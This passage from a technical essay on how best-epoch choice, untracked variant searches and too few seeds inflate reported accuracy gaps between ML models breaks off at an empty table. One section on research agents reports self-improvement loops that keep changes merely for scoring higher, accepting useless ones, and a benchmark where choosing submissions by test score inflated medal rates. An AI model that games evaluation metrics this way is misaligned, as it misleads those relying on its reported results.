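More validation data clearly led to better choices, but in the first two rows mostly by preventing bad ones. With 32 examples, the chosen checkpoints in the 60 mathematics runs were 0.31 pp worse than the final checkpoints on average, although the interval just includes zero. With about 300 examples, the two were level. The intervals are still consistent with a real gain of a few tenths of a point, as large as B's lead over A. The learning rate fell steadily in all the runs, which probably makes the final checkpoint hard to beat. It may compare less well when the learning rate stays constant.

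The average effect was smaller in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), which covers 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. Roth compared models whose training stopped when their score on the test data was best with models that stopped without using the test data. Roth measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Stopping on the test data raised AUC by 0.008 on average and raised it in 76% of the datasets. AUC and accuracy aren't interchangeable, but on a 100-point scale the average increase is 0.8 points, twice B's lead over A. The median dataset had only about 1,900 rows, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to images and text.

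### When an earlier checkpoint really is better

Developers who keep the best epoch can argue that this is right when a model overfits. A network that trains for too long may start to memorise its training examples, which lowers its accuracy on new ones. Final-epoch accuracy (the accuracy at the end of the planned training) then understates the accuracy the recipe can achieve.

This often happens when some training labels are wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) explains that models tend to learn useful patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. It reports test accuracy in three ways: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the value at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. Only the third comes from a choice a developer could make without looking at the test set.

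There can also be real differences between checkpoints when the new data differ from the training data. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained two kinds of network to recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity. They used one group of recordings to choose a checkpoint and another to score it, first with 5 candidate checkpoints per run and then with 80.

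When all the recordings came from the same session, the extra candidates raised one network's score by 6.24 points on the recordings used for choosing but lowered it by 1.24 points on the rest, with an interval that includes zero. When Suo and colleagues trained on one session and tested on another, between 5% and 82% of the increase carried over to recordings not used for choosing, across three datasets and both networks. These gains required labelled recordings from the new session. When a separate validation session was used for choosing, having more candidates produced no clear gain.

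The reply is correct about choosing a checkpoint, but it doesn't justify reporting that checkpoint's score on the data used to choose it. Suppose a model's underlying accuracy peaks at 94.2% around epoch 60 and falls to 93.2% by epoch 100. A checkpoint from near the peak is then a percentage point better than the one from epoch 100. But several epochs near the peak are almost equally good, and the highest validation score among them might be 94.4% by chance. The developer should keep that checkpoint but expect its accuracy on new data to be about 94.2%.

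Moon and colleagues checked whether an earlier epoch was generally better for their intrusion detectors. For each of 40 models, they used the epoch with the best average score across the other 39. The resulting averages were within 0.04 of the final-epoch averages. Choosing each model's epoch by its own test score gave averages 0.12 to 0.33 higher. Overfitting that starts at the same epoch in every run therefore can't explain the advantage. Each run could still have its own real peak, and ruling that out would require scoring the chosen checkpoints on other data. The check also needs several runs of the recipe, which the developer of A and B doesn't have.

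#### Choosing by loss, and stopping early

A developer can reduce the inflation by reporting the accuracy at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, since they didn't choose that epoch for its high accuracy, but the checkpoint may be worse. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell below the best test accuracy at any epoch. Across two image datasets, for classifiers trained with cross-entropy (the standard loss), the shortfall was at most 1.8% in 95% of cases when they chose by validation accuracy, and at most 18.3% when they chose by validation cross-entropy.

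The lowest validation loss may come too early, because a few confidently wrong answers can raise the average loss while accuracy stays level or improves. In Chang and colleagues' language models, the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss were 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the final ones.

Apicella and colleagues then also used the validation score to decide when to stop, ending training after 20 epochs without an improvement. On tabular data, with cross-entropy training and validation accuracy as the criterion, the 95th percentile of the shortfall rose from 10.4% to 19.8%. A single lucky score can probably cause this, because later epochs fail to beat it and training ends too soon. No criterion was best in every setting. The shortfalls are somewhat exaggerated, since the best test accuracy at any epoch is itself inflated by selection.

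Early stopping also complicates comparisons. If A stops at epoch 40 and B at epoch 90, B has had more chances at a lucky score, even though both followed the same rule.

### Ways to report a score without the inflation

The simplest remedy is to decide before training to compare the models at their final epoch. This avoids the inflation that comes from selecting the best epoch, and it needs no extra data. It works best when the learning rate decays, because the model then barely changes over the last epochs. With a constant learning rate, accuracy keeps fluctuating from epoch to epoch after it levels off, so the final value is noisy.

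Any selection rule works only if the developer keeps to it. *TrialJev* (2026), which tests language models on judging whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, chose checkpoints by their loss on only 15 development patients. In one run this loss fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04. For the smallest model, the result depended on the selection rule, but the researchers kept the rule they had fixed beforehand. After the main analysis, they scored later checkpoints for two other runs as a check, and test accuracy changed by only +0.30 and −0.14 points.

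Averaging the scores of the last checkpoints also avoids selection, and it removes much of the epoch noise. Heineman and colleagues used small language models to predict which of two training datasets would give the better large model. Averaging the final checkpoints' scores raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for an average over 30 benchmarks. On single benchmarks the effect was small, and on several it was slightly negative. These results use a measure based on the probability of the correct answer, which fluctuates less than accuracy, so they may not show how much averaging would help with accuracy.

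For A and B, with the epoch noise and 10 effective draws assumed above, the three ways of scoring compare as follows:

| Score reported for each model | Average error in the gap | Standard deviation that epoch noise adds to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best epoch | 0.15 pp in B's favour | 0.13 pp |
| Final epoch | none | 0.22 pp |
| Average over the plateau | none | 0.07 pp |

The final epoch's accuracy is unbiased but noisy here, because the example assumes that accuracy keeps fluctuating until the end. Averaging accuracy over several epochs also avoids the bias from choosing the best epoch, and the result is less noisy. Averaging reduces only the noise within each run, so the gap still includes the difference between the two seeds.

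An average of scores describes a typical late checkpoint, not a particular model that someone could ship. Averaging the checkpoints' outputs, such as the probabilities they give to each class, produces a usable classifier. It is often more accurate than its members but takes more compute to run, because every image has to go through several networks. A developer who does this for B has to do it for A too, or the comparison will mix the effect of the recipe with the effect of averaging.

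Averaging over late epochs is the wrong choice if the model overfits. The developer should instead choose the epoch on the validation set and report that checkpoint's accuracy on a separate test set. The test score is unbiased as long as nobody uses it to revise that choice.

If there is no test set, splitting the validation set gives a similar result. The developer chooses each model's best epoch on 5,000 images and scores it on the other 5,000, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. All 10,000 images count toward the final score, and the developer never scores a checkpoint on the images used to choose it. This requires no retraining if the developer saved each epoch's predictions, which amount to only a million labels per model for 100 epochs. Frames from the same video must go into the same half.

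*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses held-out scoring on a set of only 100 prompts. For each of 200 random splits, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest success rate on 50 prompts and recorded its rate on the other 50. They kept the checkpoint picked most often. To match an earlier evaluation, they reported its score on all 100 prompts, but they used the held-out scores to check that this figure wasn't inflated.

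Splitting makes the choice of the best epoch noisier because it uses only half the images, so the chosen checkpoints may be slightly worse than those chosen on the full set. This hardly matters with 5,000 images, but it might with 50, given how badly the choices turned out when Chang and colleagues used 32 examples. For A and B, averaging over the plateau is the better option unless their curves fall towards the end.

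### When only best-epoch scores are available

A reader of someone else's results may have only the two best-epoch accuracies. If the results also include a plot of validation accuracy, the reader can estimate each plateau's average by eye and compare those instead. The reader then doesn't need to calculate expected maxima, because the plot shows how far each peak is above its plateau.

Without a plot, the training details give some idea of which model the bias favors. If both models trained for the same number of epochs, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of evaluations, most of the inflation probably cancels in the gap. If one trained for longer or kept a constant learning rate, its score is probably more inflated.

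Suppose each model had 10 effective draws and an epoch noise between 0.05 and 0.20 pp. Each score is then between 0.08 and 0.31 pp too high, and the corrected gap between A and B could be from 0.17 to 0.63 pp. This range is as wide as the gap itself, so it makes little sense to report a single corrected number. When a paper compares its own best-epoch score with a rival's final-epoch score, only its own score needs this correction. If the noise is 0.20 pp, choosing the best epoch accounts for 0.31 pp of a 0.40 pp lead.

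A score labelled "test accuracy" may need the same correction, because some developers use the test set to choose the epoch. Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine intrusion detectors and found that four used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a combination of models or a threshold. For one of the four, the paper described a threshold based on the false-alarm rate, but the code set it from test results, so the code is worth checking as well as the paper. If neither makes clear which epoch a score came from, it is safer to assume it was the best one.

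## Correcting for the number of variants and seeds tried

Choosing the best epoch inflates a score within one run, and choosing the best of several runs has the same effect. If the developer tried other seeds, hyperparameters or architecture changes and dropped them in favor of B, then B's score is probably too high, even if it comes from a single run.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) reports that researchers commonly train many copies of a network, often with different hyperparameters, and present the one with the best validation score as their "single model" result. Of more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension test, most gave only such a result and didn't mention the number of runs. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) found that of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference,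 about three-quarters gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

### Twenty changes that do nothing

Suppose the developer tries 20 changes to recipe A, none of which has any real effect, and trains each variant once. Let σ be 0.15 pp, about what Jordan measured for a similar recipe. The best of the 20 scores is then expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above their average by chance, according to the expected-maximum formula used earlier for epochs. That is 0.28 pp, or 28 images.

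The developer then compares the best variant with a single run of A, which has seed noise of its own:

| Useless variants tried | Average inflation of the best score | Chance that the best one leads A by at least 0.4 pp | Gap needed for significance after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 3% | 0.42 pp |
| 5 | 0.17 pp | 11% | 0.55 pp |
| 20 | 0.28 pp | 24% | 0.64 pp |
| 100 | 0.38 pp | 44% | 0.74 pp |

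Under these assumptions, a lead of 0.4 pp would be fairly surprising if B was the only variant tried, but unremarkable if B was the best of 20.

Roth measured how this kind of inflation grows with the number of seeds tried when nothing else changes. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, reporting the best of 5 seeds raised AUC by 0.012 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second increase is 2.2 times the first, as the formula predicts for normally distributed scores. Logistic regression gives the same model with every seed, so its inflation was zero.

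Searching is still worthwhile if some changes help. Suppose the variants' true accuracies differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 pp. The best of 20 scores is then about 0.34 pp above average, and about 0.10 pp of that comes from higher true accuracy. The developer should keep the winner, but its score overstates its true accuracy by about 0.24 pp on average.

### The Bonferroni correction

The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so running 20 tests at 0.25% each keeps it at or below 5%. A test at 0.25% requires a gap of 3.02 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 required at 5%. If σ is 0.15 pp, the standard error of a gap between two runs is 0.21 pp, and the threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.64 pp.

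The correction makes real improvements harder to detect. A variant that is truly better by 0.4 pp would pass the uncorrected threshold 47% of the time and the corrected one only 13%.

The correction is also stricter than necessary when the comparisons are correlated, because correlated scores give fewer separate chances of a lucky result. All 20 gaps share A's single run, but accounting for this exactly lowers the threshold only to 0.62 pp. Correlation matters more when the variants share training runs. If the developer trained four networks and applied five slightly different ways of averaging predictions to each, the five versions of one network would share its seed noise. There may then be little more than four separate comparisons, for which the threshold is 0.53 pp. Twenty separately trained variants still need the higher threshold even if their recipes are similar, because each run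 has its own seed noise.

Choosing among eleven algorithms inflated AUC by 0.013, the same as using only one, and Roth attributes this to correlation among the algorithms. But with only one algorithm there is nothing to select, so something else must have produced at least part of the 0.013. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about correlated candidates.

### When the baseline gets less tuning

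A new method tuned over 20 runs has an advantage over a baseline run once, even if both are equally good. As with epochs, the inflation from picking the best run cancels on average if both methods get the same number of runs and their scores are equally noisy.

Tuning can also produce real gains in test accuracy. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension network 197 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Picking the best model by validation score raised expected test accuracy from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. A baseline trained only once could therefore score two points lower simply because nobody tuned it.

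Rerunning seeds was much less useful than varying hyperparameters. When Bajgar and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters, the correlation between validation and test accuracy was at most 0.18 for the two networks they studied, compared with 0.83 when they varied the reading network's hyperparameters. This fits Jordan's finding that a lucky seed's advantage mostly doesn't carry over to other images.

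Tuning does not always help. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches and found that the harm from excessive tuning was usually mild. In about 10% of cases, however, the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

Dodge and colleagues point out that unequal tuning budgets don't always invalidate a comparison. If the model with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more wouldn't reverse the result. So if the developer tuned A heavily and ran B once, B's lead needs no correction for tuning. But if the model with the larger budget wins, the method, the budget or both could be responsible, and the new method usually has the larger budget.

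### The expected best of n runs

Bajgar and colleagues propose comparing models by Boo_n, the expected score of the best of n runs. If one team made 8 runs and another made 50, both can report what the best of 5 would score on average. Bajgar and colleagues argue that Boo_n suits developers who train several models and deploy the best one, for whom the average of all runs is too pessimistic.

To estimate it from R runs, the developer ranks them from worst to best by validation score and takes a weighted average of their test scores. The run ranked j gets the weight

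> (j/R)^n − ((j − 1)/R)^n

which is the chance that it would be the best of n random draws from the R runs. With 10 runs and n = 5, the best run gets a weight of 41%, the second 26% and the third 16%.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that these weights give estimates that are too low on average. The formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, so the "best of five" is sometimes the best of only four different runs. Averaging over every group of five different runs removes the bias and gives the best of the ten runs a weight of 50%. In one simulation with 25 runs, the biased estimate put the wrong model ahead once n reached 20. With 50 runs and n = 20, nominal 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the runs contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Keeping n well below the number of runs is safer.

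Boo_n assumes that runs are independent. This is true for new seeds and random hyperparameter search, but not when a developer looks at each result before deciding what to try next, as most people do. Researchers also have some freedom to choose an n that makes their model look better.

### Accuracy as a function of the tuning budget

Dodge and colleagues plot the expected best validation score against the number of trials, n, instead of choosing one n. They use the same weights, so Tang and colleagues' criticism, which was aimed at this method, applies here too. The curve needs no runs beyond the original search.

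Which model did better often depended on the number of tuning trials. In sorting film reviews into five grades, logistic regression was ahead with fewer than 10 trials and a neural network was ahead with more. Dodge and colleagues also re-tuned four models from a paper that had introduced one of them. The simplest baseline matched its published score after about 2 trials, and the paper's own model did so after about 20. With many trials, all four improved substantially on their published scores, which suggests that the original comparison had undertuned the baselines.

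These curves leave out the tuning that people did before the search began. A familiar model starts with well-chosen hyperparameter ranges because others have spent years finding them, so 20 trials may be more than enough for it but too few for a newer model. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. The curves also use validation scores, which selection inflates. With σ at 0.15 pp, a curve for 20 variants that don't improve the model would still climb by 0.28 pp, so a rising curve doesn't prove that tuning helps.

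Neither method can help compare A and B yet, because each was trained only once and the expected best of one run is just that run's score.

### Picard's hidden search and the evidence against it

Picard regards trial and error as an unintended search for lucky seeds, which teams working on similar methods may extend without knowing it. If a thousand equally good runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 pp, the best would score about 0.49 pp above their average. Picard did not measure how much of any published lead came from lucky seeds, and he stresses that the methods do work.

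New test data should show whether years of such searching have badly distorted benchmarks. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, while Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that test-set reuse had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues argue against that explanation because newer models, which had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost less than older ones. Each additional point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

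*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, but saw their scores on the other part only at the end. The two sets of scores were generally close. Among the top submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and most of the exceptions were in competitions where the test set was tiny or its two parts weren't random samples of the same data.

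Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review possible explanations for why overfitting to a shared test set is less than the number of submissions would suggest. One is that the submitted models make very similar predictions, so thousands of submissions provide far fewer distinct chances to fit the test set by luck.

These studies are good evidence that large gains on heavily used benchmarks are real, but they can't show whether a gap of 0.4 pp is. An effect of "less than 1%" could be twice as large as that gap. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the models ranged from 83% to 98%, so a few tenths of a point from a lucky seed would hardly show in the trend. Where trained weights weren't available, Recht and colleagues retrained the model, which would have replaced any lucky seed behind the published score.

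Their ImageNet results include a gap of this size. On the old images, the first-placed model scored 82.9% and the fourth-placed model 82.5%. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, and the fourth-placed model moved up to first. The 0.4-point lead on the old images didn't determine which model would rank higher on the new ones, though a test on 10,000 new images doesn't prove the two are equal.

### Research agents that keep whatever scores higher

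Software agents now run this kind of search automatically. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a loop it credits to Andrej Karpathy, in which the agent tries one change at a time and keeps it only if it raises the score. Such loops can raise their score just by changing seeds.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a self-improvement loop keeps a change that doesn't help. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples. Over 30 repetitions, 75 of about 390 accepted changes, or 19%, didn't help or did harm. With 10,000 evaluation examples instead of 2,000, the share was still about 17%.

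| Rule for accepting a change (2,000 examples) | Accepted changes per repetition | False acceptances in 30 repetitions | Final real improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 pp |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 pp |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 pp |
| Sun and colleagues' own rule | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 pp |

Under their rule, the agent sees only which change won, if any, and not the scores, and early rounds get more of the permitted error. The rule avoided false acceptances, meaning changes whose gain disappeared on other examples, without losing the real gains. But the naive loop ended up with an equally good classifier, because its large improvements outweighed its mistakes. Keeping whatever scores higher can therefore be a reasonable way to search for a better model, even if it is a poor way to learn which changes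 work. Because the gains were checked on other examples, the experiment doesn't directly show how many changes would fail with a new seed.

In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-improvement method based on majority voting taught a model to solve 20 of 175 problems it had previously failed, but the model then failed 11 it had previously solved. With two other seeds, the model lost more problems than it gained, 29 against 19 and 24 against 18. A loop that ran only the first seed would have kept the method.

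By contrast, Bertran and colleagues found that validation scores stayed close to scores on data their agents never saw, even after up to several hundred attempts on each of eight datasets. The agents overfitted seriously when they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score above all else. In ordinary searches, where the agents learned only whether each model was a new best, the two scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 pp on five classification tasks. That difference is small for a search that gains many points, but it could easily be as large as B's lead.

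*AIRA_2* (2026) cites a result from a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, where choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be selection inflation, since the same test scores were used to choose the submissions and award the medals.

People could copy a safeguard from the spacecraft-control agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026). The agent measures seed noise before crediting any improvement, then reruns its best result with new seeds and reports the average of the reruns.

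### What to ask the author

A reader needs to know how many runs the author made before choosing B. The count should include abandoned variants, reruns after a disappointing score, runs the author stopped because they looked bad, and runs by colleagues on the same validation set. It can leave out runs that crashed before producing a score.

The need for a correction also depends on how the author chose the reported run. If they fixed the recipe in advance and reported the first run, there is nothing to correct. If they picked the run with the highest validation score and then measured that model once on a separate test set, this selection doesn't inflate the test score. If they reported the highest validation score itself, the correction applies in full.

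The same questions apply to A, including who tuned it and for which dataset. A baseline score copied from an older paper may come from a larger search than B's, or from no search.

Authors often don't remember how many variants they tried, but a rough count is enough. At a σ of 0.15 pp, going from 20 to 100 useless variants adds only 0.10 pp of inflation, while going from 1 to 20 adds 0.28 pp.

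## Running repeats: how many, what to vary, which test

Even after correction, the gap between A and B is a single noisy difference. To find out which recipe is better on average, the developer has to train both again with new seeds. The developer should exclude the original two runs from the new averages. B's high score was the reason for looking further, so it was probably lucky, and including it would bias the comparison toward B.

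### The run-count formula

If the developer trains each recipe n times, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). The gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only about half the time, because luck shrinks the gap as often as it widens it. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Writing d for that true difference and solving for n gives

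> n per model ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

The formula treats σ as known. If the developer estimates it from the same few runs, the threshold for significance rises, which usually requires one more run per model and occasionally two. The table includes these extra runs.

| Seed standard deviation σ | Runs per model to detect 0.1 pp | 0.25 pp | 0.4 pp | 1 pp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 pp | 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
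| 0.15 pp | 37 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 pp | 100 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.50 pp | 394 | 64 | 26 | 6 |

The gap between A and B was about 0.25 pp after the correction for the best epoch. With σ at 0.15 pp, the formula gives 5.7, and the developer needs 7 runs of each recipe, or 14 in all.

The observed gap probably overestimates the true difference, though, so using it as d is optimistic. If real differences between such recipes have a standard deviation of 0.3 pp, the earlier Bayesian calculation shrinks 0.25 pp to 0.17 pp, and the number of runs needed doubles to 14 each. Setting d to the smallest improvement that would change the developer's decision is safer. If B costs twice as much to run and only a gain of at least 0.5 pp would justify that, the developer doesn't need enough runs to detect 0.17 pp.

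At 90% power the multiplier is 21 instead of 15.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to calculate how many runs their comparisons of Greek reasoning models would have needed. With σ at 4.4 pp, they needed about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 pp, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 pp, more than they could do in either case. They estimated σ from only three runs, and across its 95% interval the requirement for the larger effect ranges from 3 runs per arm to about 400.

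Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per algorithm, enough to detect an algorithm that would beat the other in 75% of single comparisons. The formula above, with its extra run, gives 19 for the same difference. Their number is higher mainly because they want 95% power.

### What two or three runs buy

Most people who repeat runs stop at two or three. The usual test for such data is Welch's t-test, which, unlike Student's original, doesn't assume that the two recipes are equally noisy. It divides the gap between the averages by a standard error estimated from the runs themselves:

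> t = (mean of B − mean of A) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each recipe's scores, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs. The gap is significant if the absolute value of t exceeds a critical value that depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the noise. Two runs per model give about 2 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30, while three runs give about 4 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. If one recipe's scores vary much more than the other's, the degrees of freedom fall, and with two runs each the critical value can approach 12.7.

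Suppose three new runs of A score 94.10, 94.25 and 94.40, and three of B score 94.35, 94.50 and 94.65. The averages differ by 0.25 pp, both standard deviations are 0.15 pp, and the standard error of the difference is 0.12 pp. The t value is therefore 2.04, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.09 to +0.59 pp. If the developer had known from hundreds of earlier runs that σ was 0.15 pp, the threshold would have been 1.96 and these scores would have been just significant.

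| Runs per model | Critical value | Smallest significant gap if both standard deviations come out at 0.15 pp | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.25 pp if σ is 0.15 pp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.30 | 0.65 pp | 17% |
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.34 pp | 35% |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.22 pp | 64% |
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.17 pp | 82% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.14 pp | 94% |

The critical values are so high because a few runs give a very imprecise estimate of σ. If the true σ is 0.15 pp, the standard deviation of three runs will fall between 0.02 and 0.29 pp 95% of the time, and it will be less than half the true value more than one time in five. Many papers report results like "94.5 ± 0.05" from three runs, and the small standard deviation may be luck. Treating these standard deviations as exact and using 1.96 as the threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 12% with three runs per model and 19% with two.

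Knopov and Shvai give a real example with two runs per method. Two ways of training an image model had average AUROC scores of 0.702 and 0.708, with standard deviations of 0.0035 and 0.0107. This left only 1.2 degrees of freedom. Even the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the four runs were compatible with a sizeable advantage for either method.

The bootstrap doesn't solve this. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores with replacement. With two runs per model and little item noise, its 95% interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of B and a run of A. That interval excludes zero whenever both runs of one model beat both runs of the other, which happens a third of the time when the two training recipes are equally good. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large seed effects, a bootstrap that resampled both runs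 and test items covered the true difference about 84% of the time with two runs per method, and close to 95% with five to eight. A common alternative, which resamples only the test items, had coverage near 53% however many runs there were.

### Planning from a pilot

A developer with no existing estimate of σ can estimate it from a small pilot and use that estimate in the run-count formula. Knopov and Shvai tried this on their collection of 1,000 runs of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They drew five pilot runs per arm, calculated the required number of runs, then drew that many fresh runs and tested them. They tested for equivalence (whether two recipes differ by less than a set margin), but a poor estimate of σ affects a test for a difference in the same way.

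Run counts chosen from the pilots were meant to give 80% power, but they gave 66% with one margin and 60% with a tighter one. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high, and the occasional large overestimate doesn't make up for this. The other is that this training recipe sometimes produces a very bad network, and ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

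To correct this, they planned with the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance instead of the estimate itself. This raised the power to 80% and 78% but required about one and a half times as many runs in total. For a pilot of five runs per model, the bound is 1.74 times the estimated variance, or 1.32 times the estimated standard deviation. If the pilot for A and B gave a σ of 0.15 pp, the developer would plan with 0.20 pp and need 11 runs of each model instead of 7 to detect a difference of 0.25 pp.

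Knopov and Shvai advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, since reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the data. The developer would then need 32 runs in total. For a gap this small, I expect most developers would do better to borrow a σ from a similar recipe, add a margin and fix the number of runs from the start.

A pilot can also miss outright failures. If one run in ten collapses, a pilot of five runs has a 59% chance of including no collapse, and then neither the average nor the standard deviation will reveal the problem. The developer should look at each score individually and treat a collapse as a separate result.

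### Du's paired protocol

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for developers who can do only a few runs. They train both the old and the new model with each seed and record the difference in accuracy. They can claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

The sign-flip test assumes that if the two models are equally good, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. It computes the average difference for every possible combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

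Du applied the rule with three seeds to image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and to a small text model on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. Du tested label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of each label, both alone and combined with stronger data augmentation or random word deletion.

| Change | Gap from one seed (pp) | Average gap, three seeds (pp) | Bootstrap interval (pp) | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
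| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AG News, smoothing | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and deleted words | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The rule never declared an improvement, and Du presents this as deliberate caution about small gains. But it could not have declared one whatever the data. Three differences have 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, and at least two of them, the observed one and its mirror image, give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with k pairs is therefore

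> 2 / 2^k

which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. (The 0.24s in the table arise because Du sampled the sign combinations at random instead of listing all eight.) An improvement of 20 points on every seed would also have scored 0.25. Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects from five seeds upwards, but with five it still can't get below 0.05. It takes at least six.

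With more pairs, the smallest possible p-value soon becomes low enough not to matter. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared reinforcement-learning agents in a small grid world. In several comparisons, all ten pairs differed in the same direction, which gave the minimum p-value of 0.002.

The bootstrap half of the rule has the opposite weakness. An average of resampled differences can't be lower than the lowest difference, so if all three differences are positive, the interval always lies above zero. If the two models are equally good, all three differences will be positive one time in eight.

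Du describes Welch's test as too optimistic because both AG News results were significant under it. The experiment can't show this, since the true effect of the recipe changes is unknown and Du designed them to bring gains of about 0.5 to 1 pp. A check on false positives needs two models known to be equal. Du did include a condition with identical old and new recipes, but trained both with the same seeds, so each pair produced the same network twice. The differences were exactly zero and every test gave a p-value of 1. This confirms that the training was repeatable, but measuring false positives would have required different seeds for the two copies.

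An unpaired permutation test, which reshuffles scores between the two models, can give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer runs than sign-flipping. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs each, it is 2/70 = 0.029. A developer who doesn't want to assume normally distributed scores therefore needs at least eight runs in total for this test, compared with twelve for sign-flipping.

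### Whether A and B should share seeds

Pairing helps if a seed that is lucky for A tends to be lucky for B too. Writing r for the correlation between the two models' scores on the same seed, and assuming equal σ, the variance of the average gap over n pairs is

> 2σ²(1 − r) / n

If the correlation r between the paired accuracies were 0.9, pairing would make the estimated gap as precise as ten times as many unpaired runs would. Pairing doesn't change the precision if r is zero, and it makes the estimate noisier if r is negative.

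Du argues that r is usually positive because both models do better on easy splits of the data and worse on hard ones. But every run in that experiment used the same split, so the split's difficulty cancels out of the gap whether or not the seeds match.

If two different recipes are trained from scratch with the same seeds, the correlation r between their accuracies is probably near zero, since Summers and Dinneen got almost the full seed variance by changing one bit of one weight. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing in general, but concede that sharing a seed for the initial weights won't help much when the architectures differ.

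A few studies have data on how closely two models' scores correlate when they share seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without the option of a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. Knopov and Shvai calculated correlations for pairs of recipes in two public collections of models. Reveron-Fonseca doesn't report a correlation, but the other figures imply it was about zero. The scores of agents with and without memory had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points over 30 shared seeds. Independent runs would have given an interval of about ±4.3 points for the gap, and the paired interval was just as wide.

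| Comparison | Shared seeds | Correlation r | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
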